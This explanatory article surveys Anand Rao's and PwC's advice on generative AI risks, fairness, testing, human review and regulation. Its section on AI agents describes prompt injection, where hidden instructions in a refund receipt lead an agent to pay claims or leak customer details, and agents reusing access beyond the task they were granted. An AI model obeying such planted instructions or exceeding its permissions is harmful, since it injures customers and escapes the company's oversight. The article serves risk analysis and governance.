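# Anand Rao on the business risks and governance of generative AI

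## Who Anand Rao is and what he means by responsible AI

Anand Rao is a computer scientist who led artificial intelligence (AI) work worldwide at the consultancy PwC and now teaches at Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon University's school of information systems and public policy in Pittsburgh. Much of his recent advice concerns generative AI, software that produces new text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in training data. A company that adopts such software has to find out what can go wrong, decide who is responsible if it does, and work out whether the software is worth the money and how it will affect staff. The first two tasks are part of AI governance, the usual term for the rules, roles and checks that determine how an organisation's people may use AI and who is responsible for the results.

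### From software agents to boardrooms

Rao earned a master's degree in computer science from the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in India in 1984, a doctorate in AI from the University of Sydney in 1988 and an MBA from Melbourne Business School in 1997, according to *Anand Rao*, his entry in ExpertFile's directory of experts. Before going into consulting, he was chief research scientist at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, where he worked on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act on separate goals and affect one another. His best-known contribution is the belief-desire-intention design, which divides a software agent's contents into beliefs (its information about its surroundings), desires (the outcomes it could aim at) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). The agent keeps to a plan until new information gives a reason to drop it, so it does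 not have to replan from scratch at each step.

The work won him a 2007 award for the most influential paper of the decade in his field, according to *Anand Rao*, his Carnegie Mellon University faculty page. Engineers typically wrote such an agent's plans by hand, so anyone could find out why it had acted by looking up the plan and the belief that triggered it. The systems Rao now advises companies on are much harder to inspect.

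He then spent more than twenty years as a partner at PwC and a predecessor firm, and became PwC's global AI leader. His team built and installed AI systems for clients in finance, insurance, healthcare, telecommunications, retail and defence. His role also included advising more than 25 countries on national AI strategy, according to Fiddler AI's *Responsible AI Podcast with Anand Rao*, which dates from his time at the firm.

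Rao had moved to Carnegie Mellon by 29 November 2023, when the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership introduced him as a professor there and a former PwC partner at its webinar on generative AI, *Getting Beyond The Hype On AI* (2023). His public biographies do not give the month of the move, and PwC's profile of him as Global AI Lead is undated.

A different Anand Rao, a professor of communication, published a book on "AI pluralism" in February 2026, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Rao publishes new book on AI pluralism* (2026). His views are not evidence of what the Carnegie Mellon professor thinks.

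### Why a fluent system can be wrong

The chatbots that made generative AI famous run on large language models, which are generative AI models that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might follow. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the true continuation would score higher next time, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. To write an answer, the finished model scores the possible next fragments, adds one of the likely ones to the text, and repeats.

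Specialists use the term hallucination for a false or invented statement that a model presents as if it were true. Suppose a customer asks how long the warranty on a particular kettle lasts. Many warranties run for one or two years, so either number is a probable answer. A model that has never come across this kettle's warranty can still give one of them, and a wrong answer will have the same grammar and tone as a right one. One expert told Fortune (2024) that the problem is hard because training rewards probable sentences, which can still be false. PwC's *6 generative AI business myths that will make you rethink everything* similarly describes generative AI as essentially a prediction tool that has learned from past examples how language or software code usually flows.

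That description is accurate but incomplete, because prediction is only the first stage in building a modern chatbot. Developers train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. They also connect it to search engines or to a company's own documents, so that it has the text of the kettle's warranty when it writes. These measures make errors rarer, but the model still composes its answer rather than looking it up, and a customer who reads a wrong answer usually has no sign that it is wrong. Rao makes this last point about medicine, where the public increasingly asks chatbots for advice and cannot easily tell correct answers from dangerous ones.

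### The three levels

Most companies use "responsible AI" to mean designing, building and using AI so that it is safe, secure, accountable and fair. Rao gave Siwicki a fuller definition in *How to apply responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, an interview that the trade publication Healthcare IT News ran on 2 October 2024. His definition covers the research, design, development and deployment of AI, which should be safe, secure, protective of privacy, transparent, accountable, interpretable, explainable, aware of bias, and fair. In common technical usage, a model is interpretable if people can follow its inner workings, and explainable if someone can give an understandable reason for a particular output. Rao arranges the nine properties in "three successive levels".

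| Level | Rao's motto | What he places there |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and secure AI | "AI does no harm" | No physical or emotional harm; factual "as needed"; secure against adversarial attacks |
| Trustworthy AI | "AI does good" | Accountable, interpretable and explainable; includes both building and governing the system |
| Beneficial AI | "AI does good for all" | Aware of bias; fair on at least one dimension of fairness |

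Rao calls the first level the minimum bar. Privacy and transparency appear in the definition, but he does not place them at any of the three levels. Later in the interview he says that healthcare systems must comply with existing privacy laws, so he may well regard privacy as part of the minimum.

For example, an online shop might use a chatbot to answer product questions and decide small refund claims.

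At the first level, the chatbot must not mislead or abuse the people who write to it. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post lists wrong product specifications and nonexistent discounts as typical factual errors. Rao's qualifier "as needed" makes sense here because an answer about a warranty has to be true, while a suggested verse for a birthday card doesn't have to be factual. Security against adversarial attacks means that a stranger cannot use a deceptive prompt to get another customer's address or a refund the shop does not owe.

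The second level applies when the chatbot refuses a refund. Somebody at the shop has to answer for the refusal, and the customer is entitled to a reason. Rao argued the same about home loans in the Fiddler AI podcast. In his view, a lender who tells a rejected applicant that the algorithm produced the answer has not offered "a good defense"; the applicant should hear which factors counted and what might lead to a better result. This is harder with a language model because, if the customer asks why it refused, the chatbot will generate a plausible reason just as it generates any other text, and that reason may not match the actual cause. The shop therefore needs a record from outside the conversation, such as the refund rule that applied and the order data the chatbot received. Rao acknowledges that generative AI is harder to explain than older systems and concludes that it needs more oversight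 and testing.

At the third level, the shop asks whether the chatbot serves all its customers equally well, including those who write in a second language. Rao's wording is fairness on "one or more dimensions", and there is a mathematical reason for it, because a company often cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose that 100 native speakers and 100 second-language speakers each claim a refund, and that 60 claims in the first group and 40 in the second are valid. A chatbot that judged every claim correctly would have the same error rate for both groups, zero, but would approve 60 claims in one and 40 in the other. To approve 50 in each group, it would have to refuse at least ten valid claims from native speakers and accept at least ten invalid ones from second-language speakers. The company therefore has to choose between definitions, and Rao does not say in the interview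 who should make that choice or on what grounds.

### Where fairness belongs

The order of Rao's levels is a bigger problem than their contents. A hiring tool that marks down qualified women harms them, which the first level forbids, yet Rao puts bias and fairness at the third. A company that treated the levels as a sequence could declare such a tool safe, launch it and leave fairness for later.

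The levels are easier to defend when read with the definition of responsible AI, which lists all nine properties without ranking them. An unfair tool therefore isn't responsible AI, however well it does on the first two levels. On that reading, the levels describe increasing ambition, and nobody should stop early. Reading "harm" narrowly would also make the levels consistent, because Rao's explanation of the first level mentions physical and emotional harm, and losing a job offer is neither, at least not directly. But the minimum standard would then be too low, since it would allow a tool that deprives people of their livelihoods. The order of the levels also makes practical sense. If a chatbot invents refund rules, it fails every customer, and the shop gains little from equal treatment until the answers are reliable.

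Rao does not address the problem in the interview. He appears to come closest in the earlier podcast, where he leans towards the opposite view. He recommends a harm assessment, in which a team asks how many people a model will affect and what happens to them if it goes wrong. In the summary, denying someone a job or a loan is more serious than showing them a badly targeted advertisement, and a wrong judgement about someone's health is worse still. The summary also lists institutional and historical bias among the questions data scientists neglect when they look only at accuracy. If being denied a job counts as harm, a biased hiring tool fails at the first level. However, Rao made these remarks before he gave the three-level definition, and nothing in either source reconciles the two.

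The podcast's version is safer for a company to follow because it bases the minimum on how the system is used. If a chatbot that gives out opening hours serves some groups worse than others, that is a defect to measure and fix. But a tool that screens job applicants has to be fair before it launches, not least because many countries outlaw discrimination in hiring.

Rao puts accountability at the second level, which creates a similar problem. A shop cannot know that its chatbot meets the first level unless someone has the job of testing it and recording what it gets wrong, so in practice some of the second level has to come before the first.

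### Rao's words and PwC's

The definition comes from a short interview in which Rao answered four questions, most of them in a few sentences. Such brief comments are typical of his public record since 2023, in which journalists usually quote him for a line or two. He told InformationWeek by email that AI without government oversight would be like a car "without brakes or a steering wheel", and told the magazine CIO that companies trying to put generative AI to regular use "need stability" while tools and models keep changing. His long experience with clients gives these opinions weight, but he offers no data with them.

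Rao speaks at greater length in a webinar and a podcast. The recording of the November 2023 webinar, which he gave with Nancy Greco, an engineer at IBM, has no published transcript. The podcast is a conversation with Fiddler AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI models. Its written version is the host's summary, and only the sentences in quotation marks are certainly Rao's. The podcast is undated, and its examples are models that approve loans or read X-rays, so applying his points to chatbots is an inference.

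Higher Education Digest credits Rao with more than a hundred articles in the business and trade press. He also wrote for the news site Quartz while at PwC, according to Quartz's *Anand Rao*. His faculty page lists one article, a 2023 paper he co-authored in the journal *Scientific Reports*. It uses data on more than 80 countries to connect private investment in AI with the goods and services in which each country's exports specialise. This research does not test his advice to companies.

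His teaching is indirect evidence of his views. Carnegie Mellon University's *Managing AI Systems* lists him as one of two faculty members on a certificate for managers that runs from autumn 2026 to summer 2027. Its governance course covers testing models for fairness, bias and accuracy together, with no suggestion that fairness comes later. However, the college wrote the description and did not specify which of the two faculty members wrote the course. Heinz College has also released four courses for public servants, listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Public-Sector AI Curriculum*, but the one on generative AI is by a colleague, Usdan (2025), in *Generative AI*, and is not evidence of Rao's views.

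PwC published guidance on generative AI around the time Rao left, including *Managing the risks of generative AI* (2023), a playbook for risk executives dated 10 July. He had been the firm's global AI leader and may well have shaped it, but it doesn't carry his byline, so it is evidence of what PwC advised rather than of his own views. Rao and PwC also organise the subject differently. PwC's *What is responsible AI* sorts risks by where they fall. Lapses in performance, security and control are risks to a single application, while compliance failures, damage to the brand, job displacement and misinformation are risks to the enterprise or the nation. Rao's levels rank what an AI system achieves for people and don't include a company's balance sheet, which PwC counts among the things at risk.

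PwC and Rao both have commercial interests in AI. PwC's document presents "PwC's Responsible AI", a package of frameworks, templates and code for clients. In February 2024, Roots Automation (2024), which makes an "AI-powered Digital Coworker", announced Rao's appointment to its board as a non-executive director. His board role matters most when he discusses whether AI will help employees or replace them.

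## Finding and ranking the risks

Rao thinks generative AI can do more harm than the AI that companies used before it. He told Siwicki that it can give wrong results in a confident tone, produce toxic language, and generate outputs that are harder to explain. Earlier business systems mostly produced a score or a category. A fraud model may wrongly rate a payment as suspicious, but it can't produce toxic language, and the bank knows beforehand what question it will answer, whereas a chatbot accepts any question, including those its owner never considered. PwC also points to the number of users, which Rao doesn't mention. Data scientists used to be the main users of AI, but anyone in a company can use a chatbot, often without knowing how the model works.

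Rao compares what the systems could do and cites no incidents. A conventional scoring model that decides thousands of mortgage applications can still do far more damage than a chatbot that drafts emails.

Rao's gravest example is medicine. He warns of "disastrous consequences" for patients and caregivers who take a chatbot's medical advice without checking with a clinician, and he wants the public taught about the danger. A business can face this problem even if it doesn't sell medical advice. For example, a customer may ask a supermarket's chatbot whether two cold remedies are safe to take together, and may act on the answer within minutes.

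### Wrong answers, and how often they occur

PwC's list of risks is longer than Rao's. It appears in the 2023 playbook and on an undated web page whose wording matches a leaflet by PwC (2023).

Inaccurate output harms a company when an employee or customer acts on it before anyone checks it. In the playbook, PwC warns finance departments in particular, because an invented figure or faulty calculation can end up in the company's accounts. *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, a September 2025 article by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, describes an airline whose chatbot misstated the company's policy. The airline blamed the AI but still had to pay a refund and legal fees.

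Lawyers have made the same mistake many times. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated falsehoods such as invented citations. Foley & Lardner put the total at more than 200 decisions, over 125 of them American, and it has grown since. We can't calculate an error rate from that count because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI without incident.

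Measured hallucination rates vary widely with the test. Arthur D. Little, a consultancy, reported early figures of 3% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 27.2% for Google's PaLM 2 chat. They come from the software company Vectara, which asks each model to summarise a document and counts the summaries that contain unsupported statements. In April 2025 OpenAI used a harder test, asking its models questions about public figures that they had to answer from memory. Its o3 model hallucinated on 33% of the questions, about twice the rate of the older o1. Such results may explain Foley & Lardner's remark that some of the newest models make more errors.

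Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages can't be used to forecast how a system bought in December 2026 will perform. The difference between the tests is still useful, because it is easier for a model to answer from a relevant document it has been given than from memory. A company can find out its own rate only by testing the system on its own questions.

### Offensive content, privacy and fraud

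Biased content starts with the training data. A model trained on millions of old job advertisements can reproduce their prejudices in a new one, and the recruiter who posts it may not notice because the text looks professional. PwC says generative AI can also create abusive or misleading material in the name of the company using it. In July 2025 the developer xAI apologised after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, some of them praising Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model rather than the model itself.

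False accusations belong in the same category. PwC's *The rise — and risks — of agentic AI* mentions generative systems that falsely linked an unnamed professor to a bribery scandal. Foley & Lardner describe a very similar case, in which ChatGPT accused an Australian mayor of bribery although he had been the whistleblower. He came close to suing OpenAI for defamation.

On privacy, PwC worries that a model could connect scattered pieces of data and so identify people whose names the company had removed. Employees can also type personal data into a public chatbot, whose provider may keep it and train other models on it, possibly in breach of privacy law.

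For *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom interviewed executives in 2025. One said that a model connected to a company's internal files sometimes shows users data they had permission to open but had never known how to find. A manager who asks for salary benchmarks might receive the directors' pay. The manager is allowed to see it because the company set the file permissions too loosely years ago, which caused no trouble while the files were hard to find. For an ordinary company, this problem seems more likely than a model that unmasks anonymous customers.

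In its playbook, PwC calls cyber attack the most immediate risk, mainly in the form of more convincing phishing. A criminal can use a few recordings of an executive to imitate the person's face, voice and writing style. Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25 million this way in 2024. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes, and made the transfers they asked for.

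### Intellectual property

A company using generative AI can leak its own secrets or copy someone else's work. Leaks usually begin when an employee asks the tool for help. In 2023 Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, so the company banned such tools from its devices. PwC feared that material entered this way could spread to competitors. No public evidence shows that Samsung's code reached competitors, but the company could not get it back.

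PwC titled its warning about the use of other people's work "Unsafe models, built on theft". It describes a scenario in which a company publishes model output that reproduces copyrighted text, images or code, and the copyright owner sues the company. Most of the large American lawsuits concern an earlier step, when developers copied works to train their models. The developers rely on fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

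Two federal trial judges ruled on that defence in June 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. Both limited their rulings to the facts before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The judge in the Anthropic case accepted training on books as fair use but treated the company's library of pirated copies separately. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, connects that sum with more than seven million pirated books, so the cost came from how Anthropic had obtained the books.

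The first American appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled on 29 September 2026 against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, as quoted in Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. They stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Critics think the court was wrong to give the headnotes copyright protection at all, which is one of the objections in Authors Alliance's *Third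 Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

The biggest pending case combines claims by authors and newspapers, including The New York Times, against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that OpenAI has cited a US government brief in its support. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that developers could have bought licences because a market for them already exists. Plaintiffs keep filing new suits, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026)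 counts eight in November alone.

A company that only buys a model will be affected mostly through its supplier, which may have to raise prices or withdraw a product. A company that builds its own tool from a competitor's material is much closer to Ross's position and should not count on fair use. PwC's list also omits the risk that a company may not own what its AI produces. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works generated by AI alone, and Mills notes that the Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to hear a challenge to that policy. If a model produces an entire advertisement, the company may be unable to stop a rival from copying it.

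### Which risk comes first

No company can give all of these risks equal attention. PwC advises companies to "set risk-based priorities", so that the teams responsible for governance, compliance, audit and AI spend most effort on the greatest risks. PwC gives no formula for ranking the risks, but it says in the playbook that assessing a system's risks apart from its use is difficult and ineffectual. This fits the harm assessment that Rao recommends in the Fiddler AI podcast.

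A common starting point is to multiply how often an error happens by what it costs. The figures below are invented, as an illustration.

| Tool | Errors per month | Cost per error | Expected cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | 20 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Refund chatbot | 10 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Medical advice tool | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 |

The rarest error ranks first, whereas a company that only counted mistakes would rank the tools in the opposite order. An executive in the MIT interviews reasoned the same way, saying that hallucinations might be improbable at their company but would have severe consequences.

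The $50,000 is much less certain than the $1,000. Twenty errors a month soon give a company a reasonable average, but the medical tool makes only one error in ten months on average. If its errors occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a first year without one is e^(−1.2), or about 30%, and a company that had such a year might well conclude that the tool was safe.

The ranking of the two tools is more reliable than the cost estimate. The medical tool would rank below the refund chatbot only if its true expected cost were under $4,000, making the estimate more than 12.5 times too high. This could happen if the true frequency and the true cost were each a quarter of the estimates, which would give $3,125. Waiting for evidence would not settle the ranking. The tools' expected costs are equal at 0.008 medical errors a month, and the company would need about 375 months, or 31 years,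 without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower.

The $500,000 covers only what the company would pay, and a patient who never sued would be injured just as badly. Rao's lowest level of responsible AI already forbids harm to people, so a company that follows him can't rank risks by its own losses alone. The average can mislead even as a measure of those losses, because the company would have to pay all at once, which may put a small clinic out of business.

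PwC's *Seven crucial actions for managing AI risks* describes a 2023 survey in which 500 executives ranked AI threats well below data breaches and ransomware. PwC, which sells help with AI risks, took this as a sign that many had yet to grasp the urgency. But a company that hardly used generative AI in 2023 may have been right to worry more about ransomware.

### When the software can act

PwC's 2023 list mostly concerns content that a person will read. An AI agent also takes actions with software tools, so it can send the email or pay the refund itself. A 2026 briefing by Van der Meulen and his co-authors, whose research centre is part of the MIT Sloan School of Management, helps show what this changes. It separates embedded risks, which a company takes on with the model it buys, from enacted risks, which the company creates by how it deploys the model. Embedded risks include flawed training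 data and unannounced updates by the vendor. Enacted risks come from choices such as which files a system may open and whether anyone checks its answers. The briefing rests on 62 interviews with executives from 41 organisations, all of them members of the centre's advisory board, and PwC is one of the centre's patrons. Such interviews are useful for discovering risks but don't reliably show how common they are.

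Most of the risks on PwC's list belong partly to each category. A company that buys a model also gets its tendency to invent facts, but the company decides whether to publish the model's answers without reading them. Samsung's leak was almost entirely enacted. The Arup fraud fits neither category, because the criminals used their own AI and could have done so even if Arup had never bought any.

Agents increase the enacted share, mainly through their permissions. Suppose a shop's refund chatbot at first only recommends refunds to a clerk. Later the shop lets it pay small claims directly, then gives it access to customers' records so it can fill in forms. Each step looks sensible, yet nobody has decided that one system should be able to both read private records and move money. Van der Meulen and colleagues call this gradual expansion "autonomy creep" and add that agents working together can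 reuse access the company granted for a single task.

An attacker also has more to gain from an agent than from a chatbot. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the system will read, such as the receipt attached to a refund claim. A chatbot attacked this way may give a bad answer, but an agent may pay the claim or send out another customer's details. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) lists prompt injection together with excessive permissions and ambiguous instructions. PwC's playbook covered the risk that attackers might manipulate a company's AI systems, but the 2023 list has no entry for what a system may do on its own.

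Agents also change the calculations used to rank risks. An estimate of ten wrong refunds a month at $400 each holds only if the mistakes stay separate and somebody notices them. An agent that misreads a new refund rule could repeat the mistake on 300 claims overnight, at a cost of $120,000. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who helped lead the 2026 International AI Safety Report, made the general point that agents can work for hours or days with less oversight than a chatbot gets from the person typing.

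PwC has revised its view. *Unlocking value with AI agents* acknowledges that companies often did not design their existing governance programmes for agents, and *How do you win the game of AI telephone?* (2025) warns against letting agents work together without guardrails. PwC's clients seem cautious as well. In a PwC survey on agents, only 38% of respondents said they were confident about delegating data analysis, even though it was among the tasks they were more willing to hand over.

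Rao seems to have said nothing in public about agents built on language models, which is surprising given his early research and his seat on the board of a company that sells a "Digital Coworker". His Carnegie Mellon University page lists agent-based modelling among his interests, but that means simulating the behaviour of many people or firms. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) is the nearest thing to a view from his old field. The paper describes traditional agents as controllable but limited, and agents based on language models as able to produce a decision in any situation, sometimes a harmful one. It recommends combining the two, with belief-desire-intention designs like Rao's supplying some of the structure. Rao advises keeping a person involved in healthcare decisions, but this is harder to do with an agent that has made hundreds of small decisions before anyone looks.

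## Assigning responsibility, testing and human review

After ranking its risks, a company has to decide who will deal with them. PwC divides this work by role, and the table applies that division to the online shop with the refund chatbot. The examples in the last column are illustrations and do not come from PwC.

| Who | What PwC assigns them | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Board and chief executive | Strategy, with attention to public policy and the company's values | Decide whether a chatbot may refuse refunds at all |
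| Chief risk and compliance officers | Governance, compliance and risk management | Set the error rate at which the shop switches the chatbot off |
| Chief information and information security officers | Cybersecurity, privacy and performance | Limit which customer records the chatbot can open |
| Data scientists and business specialists | Formulating problems and prompts, validating and monitoring outputs | Test answers before launch and keep sampling them afterwards |

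PwC's playbook adds work for lawyers, who will need more technical knowledge than they usually have, and internal auditors, who will need new methods.

The roles overlap in places. PwC assigns privacy to the information and security officers on its web page, but to the chief data and privacy officers in the playbook. If the chatbot sends one customer another customer's address, each officer may have thought that the other was checking. Neither document names one person who is responsible for a particular system, and a company would do well to appoint one. PwC also assigns no role to the clerk who reads the chatbot's drafts, though it gives general advice to teach employees when and how to verify a model's output.

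In the Fiddler AI podcast, Rao recommends a simpler arrangement called the three lines of defence. He borrowed it from financial firms, which had by then spent about 25 years managing the risks of their own models. In the usual version, the people who build and run a system form the first line. Risk and compliance staff form the second line and challenge the first, while internal auditors form the third and check the other two. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* argues that AI companies could use this arrangement to find risks that nobody is covering.

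Rao presented PwC's responsible AI framework at a conference in 2019, according to O'Reilly's *A practical guide to responsible AI*, so his scheme and the firm's have a common history. PwC still recommends the three lines. Jennifer Kosar, the firm's AI assurance leader in the United States, reports in PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI* that IT, data and engineering teams now lead responsible AI at 56% of organisations, whereas committees were common earlier. She welcomes this because those teams are closest to the systems. But it also means that engineers with a launch date to meet are judging their own work, so the second line needs the power to delay a launch.

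### Testing before launch and after each update

Rao told Siwicki that generative AI needs wider governance and oversight, and "rigorous testing under different contexts". He wants healthcare organisations to test, evaluate, verify and validate a system before using it on a large scale. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. A shop's chatbot that applies the refund rules correctly passes verification, but it fails validation if customers can't understand its replies.

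Rao doesn't list the contexts or set a pass mark. Testing each context separately matters because a company that looks only at the average can miss a high error rate in one of them. Suppose the shop tests its chatbot on 900 questions in English and 100 in Spanish, and finds nine wrong answers in English and eleven in Spanish. The overall error rate is 2%, which may look acceptable, but the rate is 1% for English speakers and 11% for Spanish speakers.

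His phrase "at a large scale" allows for a small trial first, but a trial can be too small to prove much. If 300 answers contain no errors, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 answers a month, that could still mean up to about 100 errors a month.

Test results also go out of date. Rao complained to CIO that tools, models and vector databases keep changing when companies need stability. A vector database stores text in a form that lets software find passages with a similar meaning, and companies use it to give a model the right documents. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Rao as saying that a company wants instructions that will hold for three months, but everything changes every two weeks.

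A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and documents that was tested. When the supplier updates the model, the shop no longer knows the system's error rate, even if the new version is better on average. The shop can keep a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, run all of them again after each update, and compare the results for each context with the old ones. It should also run a few questions every day, because a supplier may change a model without telling its customers.

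The set of test questions has to be fairly large. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%. On 200 questions, the shop would expect four errors before the update and eight after it, but about one time in ten it would find four or fewer after the update and miss the change. With 2,000 questions, it would expect 40 and 80 errors and be very unlikely to miss the difference. If a person needs three minutes to check each answer, one round takes 100 hours. Updating every two weeks would then take 2,600 hours of checking a year, against 400 hours for updating every three months. Software can check some of the answers, which lowers both figures, but Rao's three-month interval still looks sound for any company whose supplier lets it stay on an older version. A company can't wait three months, though, to install an update that fixes a security flaw.

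### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Testing can't find every error in advance, so many companies also have a person check the system's output. In this arrangement, known as a human in the loop, a person reviews or makes the decision that an AI system informs. Rao told Siwicki that it must be essential to "most, if not all" uses of AI in healthcare, where AI should mainly support human decisions.

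His rule depends on the person noticing when the system is wrong. People probably don't do so reliably, because they tend to trust automated output and discount evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

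The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 12 times in 40, so the percentages don't carry over directly to real clinics. But a more accurate tool could make the bias worse, because reviewers would see more correct answers between errors and learn to trust it. With an error rate of 2%, a reviewer reads on average 49 correct answers for every wrong one, compared with the ten correct suggestions in the experiment.

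The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. A clerk is in the same position when approving a draft takes one click but correcting it means rewriting a paragraph.

Rao counts explainability as part of trustworthy AI, but according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. The same review describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped a great deal but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice.

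The people who gain most from AI may also be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses of rare blood disorders, but not specialists' diagnoses. Much of that improvement disappeared when the suggestions were biased. This complicates Rao's rule, since a hospital would save most by giving the tool to its junior staff.

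Human checking can work well, however. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because a doctor can compare the note with her memory of the conversation, whereas the radiologists had only the image and their own judgement. Even so, reviewers may miss something the software left out, because nothing on the page draws attention to it.

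A company can use that difference when it designs the job. The shop's clerk should see the order data and the refund rule next to the chatbot's draft, and preferably decide on the refund before reading the draft. The shop can also plant known errors among the drafts. If it plants 100 and the clerks find 60, it can estimate what share of real errors they catch, and the clerks learn how far to trust the chatbot.

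### What review costs and what it leaves

Suppose the chatbot drafts 10,000 answers a month, 2% of them are wrong, and clerks read every draft before it goes out. If the clerks catch 80% of the 200 wrong answers, they stop 160 and miss 40. At three minutes per answer, the review takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. That is slightly more than three hours of work for each error caught.

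The share of errors that the clerks catch is the least certain of these numbers. The table shows how the result changes with catch rates from the medical studies. Those studies involved different tasks, so the rows give a plausible range rather than a forecast.

| Share of errors caught | Where the rate comes from | Errors left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Checking of speech-recognition notes | 25 |
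| 80% | Assumption in the example | 40 |
| 45.5% | Very experienced radiologists | 109 |
| 19.8% | Inexperienced radiologists | 160 |

The company pays for the same 500 hours in every row. Three minutes per review may also be too little. In the simulations that *For the record* covers, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, and at that speed the shop's review would take 750 hours. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may even spend longer correcting AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. A company therefore has to weigh review time against whatever the software saves.

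A cheaper plan is to review only the answers that could do serious harm, which fits Rao's advice to judge a system by what happens to people when it fails. If 2,000 of the 10,000 answers concern money or health, clerks could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 333 hours. If errors are spread evenly, 160 wrong answers among the other 8,000 would reach customers without review. That may be tolerable if they are about opening hours, but not if the shop has sorted the answers badly and some of them could do serious harm.

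### Rao on regulation and the AI race

So far these checks have been voluntary. Governments can make some of them compulsory, and Rao has commented on this several times. On the Fiddler AI podcast, while he was at PwC, he gave the lack of regulation as one reason most organisations were still only experimenting with responsible AI.

In *Should Government Be Allowed to Regulate AI?*, an InformationWeek article from April 2024 (Edwards, 2024), Rao said that regulation would eventually be necessary because unregulated AI could amplify bias, injure people physically or psychologically, and erode trust in the technology. But he also thought that companies had ample incentives to regulate themselves, and that governments could sensibly hold back where self-regulation worked. He thought they should intervene when the risks become substantial and when a few firms are competing for dominance.

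By August 2025, Rao sounded more alarmed about AI and less interested in regulating it. In *I've been a thought leader on operationalizing AI for over 35 years*, a commentary for Fortune, he responds to President Trump's executive orders to speed up the building of AI infrastructure and promote American AI exports (Rao, 2025). He describes a global arms race in which Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $320 billion on AI that year, while the EU, India and China put in public money. He fears that the technology giants will win the race while doing ruinous harm to society, including lost jobs and rising emissions from data centres. Yet he concludes that the answer is "less about regulation and more about using AI responsibly", while earning users' trust. He still wants some regulation, combined with common sense and introduced at a pace that society accepts.

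Rao's emphasis changed, but he wanted both regulation and voluntary restraint in each article. The change is partly because in 2025 he was discussing a single set of rules for the whole world, which he considered unrealistic since every country already has AI. He could doubt that plan and still support national laws.

This conclusion doesn't follow well from the rest of his commentary. In 2024 he gave two conditions under which governments should not hold back: substantial risks and a few firms competing for dominance. In 2025 he described a possible catastrophe and four companies with enormous budgets, and called the industry "totally unfettered". Under his 2024 conditions, the case for regulation had become stronger.

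Edwards also interviewed two people who were more sceptical. One was Rebecca Engrav, a lawyer who co-chairs the AI practice at Perkins Coie. She would first ask whether an existing law already covers the problem. She argues that laws written for one technology become outdated, especially in the United States, where legislators seldom update them. She thinks a new rule makes sense only if people broadly agree on a substantial harm that is likely to recur and that the new rule could remedy but existing law can't. In 2024 she thought nobody knew enough to predict which rules would reduce risk without holding back competition.

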